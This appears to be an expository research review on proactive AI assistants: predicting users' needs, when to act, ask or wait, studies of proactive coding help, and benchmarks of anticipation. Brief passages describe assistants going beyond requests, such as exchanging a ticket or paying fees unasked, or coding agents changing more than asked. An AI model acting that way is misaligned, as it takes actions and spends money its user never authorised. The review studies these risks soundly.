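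Eighteen people ran the software on their last 200 emails, and each judged ten of the resulting statements. Of these, 76% were correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The full system scored 0.17, better than the 0.36 scored by a version that couldn't look up related statements (lower is better). Most of the remaining error came from too little confidence, which the researchers consider safer than too much.

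The score of 0.17 is only slightly better than the 0.18 a forecaster would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 0.76, the overall success rate. By this measure, the separate confidences added little information. The most confident statements were all correct, however, which is useful.

### Language models expect people to be too rational

Some prediction errors are systematic. If Ines takes the seven o'clock train only because she has never noticed a later one that would suit her better, a forecaster that assumes people choose well will wrongly predict the later train every month.

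*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of error in five models from 2024. The researchers asked the models to predict how people would choose between gambles, such as a guaranteed $5 or an even chance of $10, using a set of 9,831 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "take the gamble with the higher expected value", while people's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61. When the researchers asked what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o's answers were less rational and closer to people's choices.

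People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second test, the models inferred someone's preferences from a choice, and GPT-4o's inferences had a 0.97 correlation with people's. An explanation of Ines's behaviour can therefore sound right to everyone who reads it and still be a poor basis for predicting what she will do next.

More recent studies mostly test models' own choices, so they don't settle whether current models still make this mistake about people. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. In a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often rational ones to questions about beliefs. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) concludes that models choose by a different mechanism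 from people, but notes that models have become better at predicting human behaviour.

It should be possible to correct the mistake, because people depart from rationality in regular ways. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) used a formula with four adjustable numbers, taken from a psychological theory of how people weigh risks, to predict people's choices about gambles. The predictions had a correlation above 0.75 with the actual choices. The gambles were different from those in the GPT-4o test, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an assistant could learn these regularities from records of real choices.

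### Getting ready for the next question

A forecast too unreliable to act on may still be useful for preparation. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) measured how much this preparation helps. They split maths problems into a background and a question. Before the model received the question, it read the background, worked out what someone might ask and wrote down any results that could help. It then used these notes to answer the question.

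When models prepared before a question arrived, they needed about a fifth as much computing afterward to reach the same accuracy. That figure excludes the computing used for preparation, which is most useful when several questions share a background. With ten questions per background, the average total cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming computing costs ten times as much while the user is waiting.

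The gain was larger for more predictable questions. Lin and colleagues measured predictability by the probability that another language model assigned to the question given the background. In one of the most predictable problems, the background was about a field of grapes with a harvest every 12 months, and the question was how many grapes the owner could harvest in two years. One of the least predictable questions followed a background about a walk to a grocery store. It was about how much time was left after a 48-minute stop for coffee, which the background did not mention.

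The model didn't have to guess the exact question for its preparation to help, since some of that work was useful for many possible questions. When Lin and colleagues had it guess the question from the background and answer its guess, it did much worse than when it prepared and then answered the real question.

The advantage disappeared in several cases:

- When the model could think for long enough after seeing the question, working without notes was slightly better, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material.
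- OpenAI's o1 model gained little from preparation on competition problems.
- When only one or a few questions shared a background, the preparation was harder to justify on total cost.
- On software tasks, the saving was only about 1.5-fold when computing was scarce, and preparation made results worse when it was plentiful.

These experiments show the value of being able to predict a question, but the questions came from maths datasets and software projects, not from anyone's behaviour over time. In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to conversations with their system, ProAct. After each reply, ProAct predicts what the user may need next and drops predictions with confidence below 0.6. It scores the rest on how relevant, new, useful and timely the information would be. If the average is at least 60 out of 100, ProAct looks up the information, then offers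 it at once, saves it for a later reply or stores it silently.

Hu and colleagues tested ProAct in 200 invented scenarios with a simulated user who had a fixed list of needs. In one, a young analyst asks how much their employer adds to their retirement savings, and will later want to know how to enrol. ProAct reduced the turns needed to cover everything essential from 8.1 to 6.9, or by 14.8%. A version that did background research without predicting the user's needs took 8.0 turns, so nearly all of the gain depended on prediction.

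ProAct anticipated 703 of the 1,572 needs that the scenario writers had marked as predictable, or 45%. It correctly anticipated at least one need in 192 scenarios, but in 82 of those the user still had to ask as many questions as before, or more. Sometimes the information came too late, or the user would have asked for it in the same turn anyway. In six scenarios, ProAct covered fewer of the essential needs than an assistant that made no predictions. In one of these, about museum conservation, it met 7 of the user's 14 needs, while the ordinary assistant met all 14.

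The number of needs an assistant anticipates is a poor guide to how much time it saves. An older method anticipated only 32 of the 1,572 needs but finished in 7.1 turns, close to ProAct's 6.9. It was given all the facts for each scenario at every turn, so it may have saved turns just by giving fuller answers.

### The data that good forecasts need

In the LongNAP study, the system's average score for five people was 0.26 when they were treated as new users and 0.38 when it had trained on their own screens. The two tests didn't use identical data, but the difference roughly shows how much an assistant gains from two weeks of recording someone's phone.

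Asking people to describe themselves is less intrusive but may not work as well. *DRACULA* (2026) tested whether language models could predict which steps people would want a research assistant to take. The models did little better than chance at first, and what users had done in similar situations predicted their choices better than how they described themselves.

The phone recordings in the LongNAP study included banking and private messages. Shaikh and colleagues needed approval from an ethics board and used servers approved for personal health data, and they acknowledge that these precautions would be very hard for an ordinary user to take. They suggest running the system on the person's own device, or having a small local model remove private details before any data leaves the device. A demonstration version of LongNAP learns from each action once and then discards the record, but it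 keeps its notes about the person. A note that someone puts off difficult work may be more sensitive than the screenshots it was based on.

The 2025 software for describing users has a filter to block information that the person wouldn't expect it to record, such as bank login details. Participants still flagged 7 of the 180 statements as violating their privacy. One was surprised to see friends mentioned by name. Ines can let an assistant read her mail, but her mother and her client may not have agreed to have their messages analysed.

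Another participant found that the software had wrongly inferred, with fairly high confidence, that they were interested in the subject of a phishing email. Anyone who has Ines's address can influence what an assistant learns about her from her inbox, and Shaikh and colleagues point out that advertisers and attackers could exploit this weakness.

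## When should an assistant go beyond the request, ask, or wait?

An assistant that can predict well what Ines wants still has to decide how much to do. Suppose she writes, "Move Friday's meeting with the Porto client to Monday." The meeting is at 9 a.m., and she has a train ticket for Thursday evening, which she doesn't mention. The assistant could respond in at least four ways.

| Response | What the assistant does | What it has to know about Ines |
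|---|---|---|
| Literal | Moves the meeting to nine on Monday | Which meeting she means |
| Context-sensitive | Moves it to eleven, so that she can travel that morning | That she will go in person and dislikes travelling on Sundays |
| Anticipating the next need | Also looks up the fee for exchanging her ticket | That she will probably want to exchange it |
| Acting unasked | Also exchanges the ticket | That she wants it exchanged now, and is happy for the assistant to do it and pay the fee |

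The literal response requires the least knowledge of Ines but isn't necessarily the safest, because she would have to travel on Sunday or arrive late for her nine o'clock meeting on Monday. In the context-sensitive response, the assistant also does only what she asked, but it uses what it knows about her to choose the hour, which she left open.

The other two responses go beyond the request. Looking up the fee relies on predicting what Ines will do next, but she loses nothing if the prediction is wrong. Exchanging the ticket is riskier, because she may be keeping the Thursday train to spend a long weekend with her mother, and the assistant would have given up her seat. Before acting unasked, the assistant has to predict her reaction as well as her next step, and it needs her permission to spend money.

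### What developers want from their models

The companies that build assistants want them to do more than follow the literal request. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part of the Spec on how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. OpenAI also wants its models to strengthen people's ability to choose and act for themselves, which is a reason not to do everything for them.

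An assistant that uses more context also has to judge what not to reveal. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes an example from the Spec in which a user asks ChatGPT to tell colleagues about a change of restaurant. ChatGPT should not mention the user's pregnancy, which it learned about in another conversation. Hardly anyone would disagree, and this may be the kind of example Mowshowitz (2026) had in mind in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* when he complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

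*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, says that helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and does not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". It also says Claude should treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. These aims can conflict when an assistant believes an instruction goes against the person's deeper interests.

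Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), and Askell and Carlsmith say much the same about Claude.

### Act, ask or wait

These principles are too broad to settle whether the assistant should exchange Ines's ticket. In 1999 Eric Horvitz, who had worked on Lumière, proposed making such choices by comparing the expected value of acting, asking the user and doing nothing.

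Suppose Ines wants the ticket exchanged with probability $p$. If she does, the assistant saves her 10 minutes by doing it. If she doesn't, she needs 30 minutes to undo the exchange. Answering a question takes her 2 minutes. The expected savings, in minutes, are then

$$\text{wait}=0,\qquad \text{act}=10p-30(1-p)=40p-30,\qquad \text{ask}=10p-2.$$

When the assistant asks, Ines loses 2 minutes whatever she answers and gains 10 if she says yes.

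If the assistant can't ask, it should act when $40p-30$ is above zero, which means $p$ is above 0.75. If it can ask, asking is better than waiting once $p$ is above 0.2. Acting is better than asking only when $40p-30$ is greater than $10p-2$, which means $p$ is above about 0.93.

| Probability that she wants it | Wait | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −1 | −26 | Wait |
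| 0.50 | 0 | 3 | −10 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0 | 7 | 6 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0 | 7.5 | 8 | Act |

Maes and Kozierok's mail agents had a similar pair of thresholds, "tell-me" and "do-it", but their users set the levels by hand.

An accurate forecast matters less when the assistant can ask. It should ask at both $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.9$, so it only has to recognise that $p$ is between the two thresholds. If it couldn't ask, it would have to know whether $p$ was above or below 0.75, and a mistake could waste half an hour of Ines's time.

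Asking helps most at $p=0.75$, where acting and waiting are equally good. There it saves 7.5 minutes, not counting the time the question takes. If the question takes more than 7.5 minutes of Ines's time, the assistant should act or wait, whatever the value of $p$.

### What the minutes leave out

A question that arrives at a bad moment can easily take up more than 7.5 minutes of the user's time. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research by Meyer and colleagues in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption when they were fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when they were working on software architecture or security. The assistant can often avoid this interruption by saving the question for a break. The same paper cites a two-month trial in which an assistant delayed its code suggestions in response to feedback, and developers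 accepted 18.6% of them instead of 4.9%.

Some mistakes take far longer than 30 minutes to undo. If undoing one took 30 hours, acting would be better than asking only when $p$ was above 0.999. An assistant would need a record of thousands of similar decisions to show that its forecasts were that reliable. Other mistakes can't be undone at all, such as sending Ines's client a message that Ines didn't want sent. For such actions, a fixed rule to ask first is safer than relying on an estimate of $p$. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment to rules, but they think clear rules make the most sense when errors are very serious.

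Mistakes also affect what the person does later. At $p=0.95$, acting saves Ines 8 minutes on average and asking saves 7.5. But the assistant will be wrong one time in 20, and after a few mistakes she may start checking everything it does. If each check takes her a minute, acting saves only 7 minutes on average, which is less than asking saves.

The calculation also leaves out permission. OpenAI's dots, for example, ask the customer before they request a refund. The request goes to the shop in the customer's name, and customers may reasonably expect to decide what others do in their name. A rule that counted only time and money might let a dot make the request without asking, because few people would turn down $300.

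### Proactive help for programmers

Much of the evidence on how people react to help they didn't ask for comes from programming, where software can record what a person was doing when the help arrived.

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Lazaro and colleagues had 18 computer science students write three small programs, each with a different version of a GPT-4 assistant. The first version mostly waited for requests. The second also offered help or changed the code without being asked, for example after the student ran the program or had been idle for 30 seconds. The third did the same, but used its own cursor and a short status message to show where it was working.

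| | On request | Proactive | Proactive and visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to interpret a response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Felt disruption, from 1 to 7 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Students took less time to understand each response from the proactive versions, but did not finish the tasks significantly faster. They also found both proactive versions more disruptive. Those two versions did not differ statistically significantly in disruption, so the benefit of the visible cursor is uncertain.

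The assistant stepped in unasked 398 times. Students used the help in 53% of cases, ignored or missed it in 35%, and found it disruptive in 12%. Timing made a large difference. Students engaged with 73% of the interventions that followed a change of several lines and 67% of those that followed a test run. The idle timer worked badly because students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. Code comments were also an ambiguous signal, since some students wrote them as notes to themselves and didn't expect a response.

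Pauses may be more informative in other kinds of work. In *Proactive VA*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2025) watched ten postgraduates analyse data with an unfamiliar visual tool and identified 105 problems. Half were difficulties understanding the data, and 22% came from not knowing how the tool worked. The researchers treated a run of long pauses as a practical sign that someone might need help. A pause can mean that a person is stuck or concentrating, so an assistant needs some knowledge of the task and the person to tell which.

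*Need Help?* (2024) looked at how often an assistant should offer suggestions. In the study, 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three proactive assistants. The proactive assistants raised the share of tests that the students' code passed by about 12% to 18%. However, they had access to the students' code and the chatbot didn't, so the extra information may explain some of this gain.

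Two of the assistants waited 20 seconds between suggestions and offered three at a time, and 80% and 90% of the students who used them preferred them to the chatbot. The third waited 5 seconds and offered five at a time, and only 47% preferred it, though it still raised the share of tests passed by 11.6%. An assistant can therefore help people get more done even if many of them would rather not use it.

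The most realistic of these studies took place in a working product. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAIDE, a feature that the researchers and others built into JetBrains' code editor, Fleet. ProAIDE offers to improve code when a request to the AI is ambiguous, when the developer has just rejected an AI edit, and when they commit their work (save a finished piece of it to the project's history). It first shows a small notice, and opens a chat only if the developer agrees. Early testers had found it intrusive when the chat opened by itself.

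Fifteen professional developers used it for five days in their normal work, and received 229 offers.

| When ProAIDE offered help | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% | – |
| After an ambiguous request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After a rejected edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Developers opened 31% of the offers made after a rejected edit, but one said these offers felt "like advertisement". In the ticket example, an offer is worth making if the chance that the person wants it is above 20%. Either an offer in the middle of a task is more disruptive than that example assumes, or opening an offer is a poor sign that the person wants it.

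Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to a suggestion in chats that ProAIDE started, and 101 seconds in chats they started themselves. They may have responded faster to ProAIDE partly because they opened only the offers that looked easy to use. Of the developers, 27% rated the suggestions as reliable, and the number of computers in use fell from 18 to 8 over the five days.

### Asking before the answer is needed

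A question that isn't worth asking for one task may be worth asking if the answer applies to many. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that Ines wants her ticket exchanged, and asking her takes 2 minutes of her time but saves her one minute on average. If her answer would settle ten such cases, the same 2-minute question would save her ten minutes on average.

In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models ask questions of this kind. They gave 20 simulated users a total of 284 standing preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The assistant first carried out everyday tasks for each user, who answered questions but didn't volunteer these preferences. It then had to act while the user was offline, for example by replying to an invitation to a crowded event. A way of asking is worth its expected benefit in later tasks minus the burden of the questions.

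Without special instructions, the eight models acted correctly in only 15% to 24% of the later tasks. When the researchers told them the relevant preference, that rose to between 83% and 97%. The low scores are partly by design, because the researchers chose preferences that would make a sensible assistant's usual choice wrong. But the gap shows that the models could usually act on a preference once they had it.

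Telling the models that they could ask about lasting preferences had little effect, and six of the eight still asked no more than about one such question every seven sessions. When the researchers made them ask one per session, seven complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions uncovered a hidden preference. The best result from either approach was 32% of later tasks, up from 20%.

Questions might be worth asking even if only 10% of them reveal a preference that matters. Asking ten questions to learn one such preference would take 20 minutes of Ines's time, less than the 30 minutes she would need to undo one mistake. But asking saves time only if she keeps answering, and she might stop because nine out of ten questions would seem pointless to her.

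The test may also undercount good questions. A real person has many more preferences than the 14 or so on each simulated user's list, and a question about a preference not on the list counted as a miss.

### Who stays in control?

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, debated Pattie Maes on whether software should act on its users' behalf. Shneiderman argued for interfaces that let people see what they are working on, change it directly and easily reverse each step. He said people could then predict what the computer would do and would remain responsible for the result. Maes replied that people had more information and tasks than they could handle, so they would have to delegate some of the work. She saw agents as an addition to direct control, and agreed that users had to be able to understand and control them.

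The programming studies give some support to Shneiderman's concern. Half of the students in the study by Pu and colleagues came to rely on the AI to write the code while they reviewed it, and some felt they understood their own programs less well. Several participants in *Need Help?* wanted to decide when proactive help was on.

Maes's point about volume has also held up. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. It found that 57% wanted an agent to check with them when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% before it changed critical code. About half had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked. Yet 69% agreed that checking code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. And 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or using the internet, without looking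 closely. Even among developers who reviewed most of the code carefully, 61% did this.

This weakens the case for asking, which assumes that the person reads the question. Suppose there is an even chance that Ines wants her ticket exchanged, and that she reads a request for approval with probability $r$ and otherwise just clicks yes. If each request still costs her 2 minutes, asking saves her

$$5r-10(1-r)-2=15r-12$$

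minutes on average. Unless she reads at least 80% of the requests, the assistant would do better to leave the ticket alone. An assistant that asks about everything may therefore give her less control than one that asks only about what matters.

People also differ in how much control they want. In the survey, differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work accounted for only 2%. One ProAIDE user wanted to call up help with a keyboard shortcut and another wanted the chat to open automatically, so no single pair of thresholds would suit both.

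When the developers in the survey described what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of their answers called for firm limits, visible actions or changes that are easy to reverse. Prediction also matters less when changes are easy to reverse. If Ines could undo an unwanted exchange in 3 minutes instead of 30, the assistant should act when the chance that she wants it is above 33%, rather than 93%.

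## How do benchmarks measure anticipation, and what have they found?

Suppose Ines's assistant moves her Friday meeting in Porto to Monday, then offers to exchange her train ticket. Researchers could judge that offer in at least four ways:

- They could compare it with a record of what she did next, and count it as right if she exchanged the ticket.
- They could look at the timing, and count it as right if she was about to look for help.
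- They could check whether the new ticket meets requirements she never stated, such as not travelling on a Sunday.
- They could measure whether she and the assistant sorted out the trip better or faster than she would have alone.

An offer can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. It could match what Ines did next but arrive while she was on the phone, or come at a good time but lead to the wrong ticket.

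A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Most benchmarks for anticipation use only one or two of these measures, so a score of 65% on one is barely comparable to a score of 65% on another.

### Early tests

In *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020), an assistant watched once as a simulated person did a household task, such as setting a table, and had to work out the goal. It then helped with the same task in a different home. The researchers measured whether the pair finished and how much time the help saved.

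*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProactiveBench, which scores a language model on whether it proposes a suitable task after reading about a user's recent activity. According to Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAgentBench*, it contains 6,790 events, and the best result from training a model on this task was an F1 score of 66.47%. F1 combines *precision* $P$, the share of the assistant's offers that were wanted, with *recall* $R$, the share of wanted offers that it made:

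$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

ProactiveBench describes both the user's activities and the assistant's proposals in words. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the user nor the assistant does anything in an app, so the test can't show what would have happened if the assistant had carried out its proposals.

More recent tests of this kind are much larger. *Act2Intention* (2026) pairs 72,511 intentions with more than 700,000 phone actions across 52 apps, and tests whether a model can understand and predict what the user intends. LongNAP does something similar with screenshots. One limit of matching a record is that an assistant would get no credit for telling Ines about the later train she has never noticed, because the record shows her taking the earlier one.

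### Finding a problem that nobody mentioned

Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactivity*, avoid part of this limit by planting the need themselves. Their benchmark, PROBE, has 1,000 cases about invented office workers. In each case, a model receives about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents, along with a description of the worker's job and colleagues and a list of about 25 possible actions. The documents contain evidence of one problem that nobody has asked about, such as paperwork that a colleague hasn't delivered.

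The model has to find the relevant documents, identify the problem, and choose the one action that would resolve it, including details such as who should receive a reminder. The other actions are plausible but worse. For example, escalating the missing paperwork to management might be the wrong choice when a reminder would do.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on the final step, with 0.40 out of 1. Pasternak and colleagues describe this as 40% success, but the scoring gives half marks when most of the important details are right, so the models may have fully resolved fewer than 40% of the cases. GPT-5 was much better at finding the documents, with an F1 of 0.65 against 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.1, yet both scored about 0.42 for identifying the problem. Their most common mistake was getting the problem's cause wrong. When a model identified the problem but failed at the action, it had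 usually picked the right kind of action but omitted or confused the details.

Three people also tried 25 cases each, in a version that left out the irrelevant documents and summarised the rest. They averaged 0.71 for identifying the problem and 0.67 for the action. We can't conclude from this whether people are better than the models, because the models were given about a hundred times as much text. One person scored only 0.46 for identification even on the short version, so a perfect score may not be realistic.

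PROBE mostly tests reading and diagnosis, because a model can solve a case by understanding the office without predicting what the worker will do next. Every case also contains exactly one problem, so a model never has to decide whether to raise one. Pasternak and colleagues acknowledge that working out when to act remains unsolved. The models they tested are from 2025 and now several generations old.

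### Choosing the moment

Tang and colleagues test timing directly, using records of real work. Volunteers, most of them students, let software take a screenshot of their computer every second for a total of more than 500 hours. The researchers divided the recordings into 28,528 events, roughly one for each stretch in one application. In 7,222 of these events, the person was using an AI tool.

The benchmark has two parts. In the "when" part, a model sees the last five minutes of activity and predicts whether the person needs help now. In the "how" part, it predicts what kind of help they want and what they will ask. The table shows results for three of the models without special prompting, plus a program that always offers help.

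| System | When: accuracy | When: precision | When: recall | When: F1 | How: right kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.4% | 60.8% | 81.1% | 69.5% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 55.5% | 93.4% | 69.7% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% | 52.7% | 96.2% | 68.1% | 28.4% |
| Always offers help | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% | – |

The last row is derived from the published scores, which imply that people wanted help at about half of the test moments. It shows that a program that always offers help comes within about three F1 points of the best model in the table, so F1 scores mean little here. Accuracy separates the systems better, and by that measure GPT-4o-mini was hardly better than chance.

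Precision would probably be lower in everyday use. DeepSeek offered help at 81% of the moments when people wanted it and at about 52% of the moments when they didn't. If people wanted help a quarter of the time, roughly the share of recorded events that involved an AI tool, only about a third of its offers would be welcome. The real share might be higher, because the researchers chose test moments that looked as if help might be needed.

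The "how" scores are also less impressive than they look. Looking up information accounted for 35% of what people used AI for, so if the test has the same mix, a program that always guessed "looking up information" would do about as well as DeepSeek. The raw percentages also don't show that it is easier to determine when to help than how. Tang and colleagues draw that conclusion from the gap between the two parts, but random guessing would get half of the first part right and do much worse on the second.

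More information about the person improved predictions. Organising each user's past behaviour into a network of linked facts raised average accuracy on timing from 53.7% to 60.1%, and on the kind of help from 31.2% to 39.6%. Training on 741 real examples helped more, raising the timing accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 57.3% to 74.0%. Training on the same number of examples written by a language model raised it only to 62.1%. The real examples came from the same pool of volunteers as the test, so the model may have learned some habits particular to this group.

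One reason why invented examples teach less may be that their timing is wrong. People tend to use AI tools in bursts, with many requests close together and then a long gap. Tang and colleagues measured this with a burstiness score, which compares the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the gaps between requests with their average length $\mu$:

$$B=\frac{\sigma-\mu}{\sigma+\mu}$$

Perfectly regular requests would score −1, and requests at random moments about 0. The volunteers scored 0.787, so the standard deviation of the gaps between their requests was more than eight times the average gap. The researchers then had a language model decide, at each of the same possible moments, whether to use an AI tool. It scored 0.166, with a standard deviation only 1.4 times the average. Ines may ask six things in ten minutes while she plans a trip and then nothing until the evening. A simulated Ines would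 spread her requests more evenly, and so would be a poor test of whether an assistant can recognise a busy spell.

Even real recordings of AI use don't show exactly when people need help. ProAgentBench treats a moment as a time to help if the person turned to an AI tool. It therefore gives no credit for welcome help that the person didn't think of, and it counts as times to help some moments when they would rather have asked in their own time. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) gets closer to what people want by having participants flag, over several days, the moments when they needed help.

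Tests of timing also need moments when the assistant should do nothing. *MemoProAgent* (2026) presents a benchmark that combines first-person video with about a year of invented memories, most of them irrelevant to the scene. When the person walks past a shelf, the assistant might have to remember that the person is out of something at home. Some clips need no response, and the benchmark scores the assistant on staying silent during them.

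### Requirements the user left out

Unlike the tests described so far, *π-Bench* (2026) starts with a request, but the request leaves things out. It has 100 tasks, 20 for each of five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. In one task, the user asks for papers on "my research theme" from a file. The user doesn't say what the theme is, how many papers to include, or that each entry needs a link to the code if there is any. The assistant may be able to find some of this in earlier conversations or files.

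Across the 100 tasks there are 524 such unstated requirements, and each one ends in one of three ways. The assistant may meet it without being told, ask a specific question about it, or do neither, in which case the user has to bring it up. The proactivity score is the share that the user didn't have to bring up:

$$\text{proactivity}=\frac{\text{met without being told}+\text{asked about}}{\text{all unstated requirements}}$$

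A separate completeness score measures how much of the finished work is right. In the table below, the first two columns are averages over tasks and the other three pool all the requirements, so the columns don't add up exactly.

| Model | Proactivity | Completeness | Met without being told | Asked about | User brought it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% | 57% | 12% | 31% |
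| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% | 61% | 11% | 28% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 64.1% | 63% | 10% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% | 44% | 10% | 46% |

Kimi K2.5 shows why the benchmark needs both scores. Its finished work was nearly as complete as the other models', but the user had to supply far more of the requirements along the way. The gap between completeness and proactivity was widest in legal handover tasks, where the nine models averaged 84% and 38% respectively. They could write the document but often didn't notice that materials were missing or that someone had to follow up.

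An assistant earns the same credit for asking a well-aimed question as for working out the answer. That is a sensible way to measure how much the assistant takes on, but it doesn't isolate prediction. If Ines's assistant asks whether she minds travelling on Sunday, it has recognised that the answer matters without predicting it. Ranked only on the requirements they met without being told, Qwen3.6 Plus comes first and GPT-5.4 third. Some of that change in ranking may come from pooling the requirements, since 195 of the 524 belong to the pharmacist's tasks.

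An assistant can also meet a requirement without knowing anything about the person if many people would want the same thing, such as a link to the code. The researchers' most useful test of whether knowledge of the user mattered removed the user's earlier sessions and repeated only the last task in each group of connected tasks. GPT-5.4's proactivity fell from 78.5% to 64.9%, and the average drop for three models was 9.5 points. Completeness fell by only 2.5 points because the user eventually supplied the missing information. Knowing the user therefore improved proactivity, but GPT-5.4 kept more than four-fifths of its proactivity score without that knowledge.

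### Getting something done together

PARE-Bench, a benchmark by Nathani and colleagues, simulates a user who has things to do and does some of them. Its 143 tasks are set on a phone with apps such as mail, messages and shopping. The user has to go through the apps screen by screen, as a person would, and sees only the start of a new email in a notification. The assistant can read everything in every app. It watches, and at each turn it either waits or proposes something, which it carries out only if the user accepts.

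For example, a user might have a half-written shopping list when a flatmate texts that they are out of soap. A good assistant would offer to add soap to the list. The main measures are the share of the assistant's proposals that the user accepts and the share of the user's goals that the user and assistant achieve together.

| Assistant | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Goals achieved | Achieved in all four runs |
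|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% |

Guessing what the user wants and doing it are clearly separate skills. The user accepted 64% of the proposals from Qwen, a model small enough to run on a phone, but it achieved only 18.5% of the goals. Claude and Gemini achieved the same share of goals as each other, though Claude interrupted less often and the user turned down fewer of its proposals. Even Claude succeeded every time in fewer than one task in five (last column), which matters for anyone who wants to rely on such an assistant.

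The benchmark also detects some bad timing that the acceptance rate alone doesn't show. Sometimes the user read more instead of immediately accepting or refusing a proposal, for instance because the assistant had offered to schedule a meeting from an email the user hadn't opened. The user did this for 18% of Claude's proposals and 75% of Gemma's.

Counting the goals achieved comes closest to measuring what assistance is for, as in the Minecraft building game, where the assistant was valuable because it saved work. But the 42% depends on how much the user can do alone. The simulated user gets only ten turns with one action each, and with the weakest assistant the pair achieved almost nothing. A real person with a free afternoon would manage many of these tasks alone, so the assistant's value to them would be the time it saved.

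### Several days with the same person

Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, argue that useful work isn't enough if it comes at the wrong time or goes further than the person wanted. Their test, Proactivity-Gym, follows a simulated user through ten scenarios of seven to ten days each. Every scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they let the assistant do without approval. The researchers score three things separately:

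- *Capability* is how well the assistant recognises needs and does the work, from 0 to 100.
- *Timing* is how often it deals with an urgent task first and puts off a competing one that can wait.
- *Depth* is how often it goes as far as this user wants, whether that means preparing something, suggesting it or carrying it out.

In one scenario, the user is buying a monitor and has 20 minutes free on Tuesday morning. Reviewing the order takes 10 minutes and discussing the warranty takes 20, so there isn't time for both. Orders close at noon, but the user can add the warranty within 30 days. Without being told that it has to choose, the assistant should bring up the order now and the warranty later.

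The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in 23 combinations with different software for running them as agents. Claude Opus 5 had the best average scores, with 65 for capability, 52% for timing and 52% for depth. Every other model scored below 20% for timing. The software also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5's timing score was 62% with OpenClaw and 41% with Claude Code.

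The low timing scores may understate what the assistants can do, because an assistant gets credit only if it explicitly postpones the less urgent task. One that deals with the order and silently leaves the warranty for Sunday scores zero. On average, the assistants chose the right task to do now in 44% of runs but explicitly postponed the other in only 11%. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning for the main tests. With reasoning at its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's timing score in one program rose from 10% to 17%, and its capability score from 50 to 59.

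More capable models tended to have better timing overall. Capability and timing had a correlation of about 0.76 across the averages for the 23 combinations. The correlation across individual runs was only 0.31, as single runs are noisy: each contains just one timing decision, which is either right or wrong. Good work in a particular run is therefore weak evidence that the assistant got the timing right in that run.

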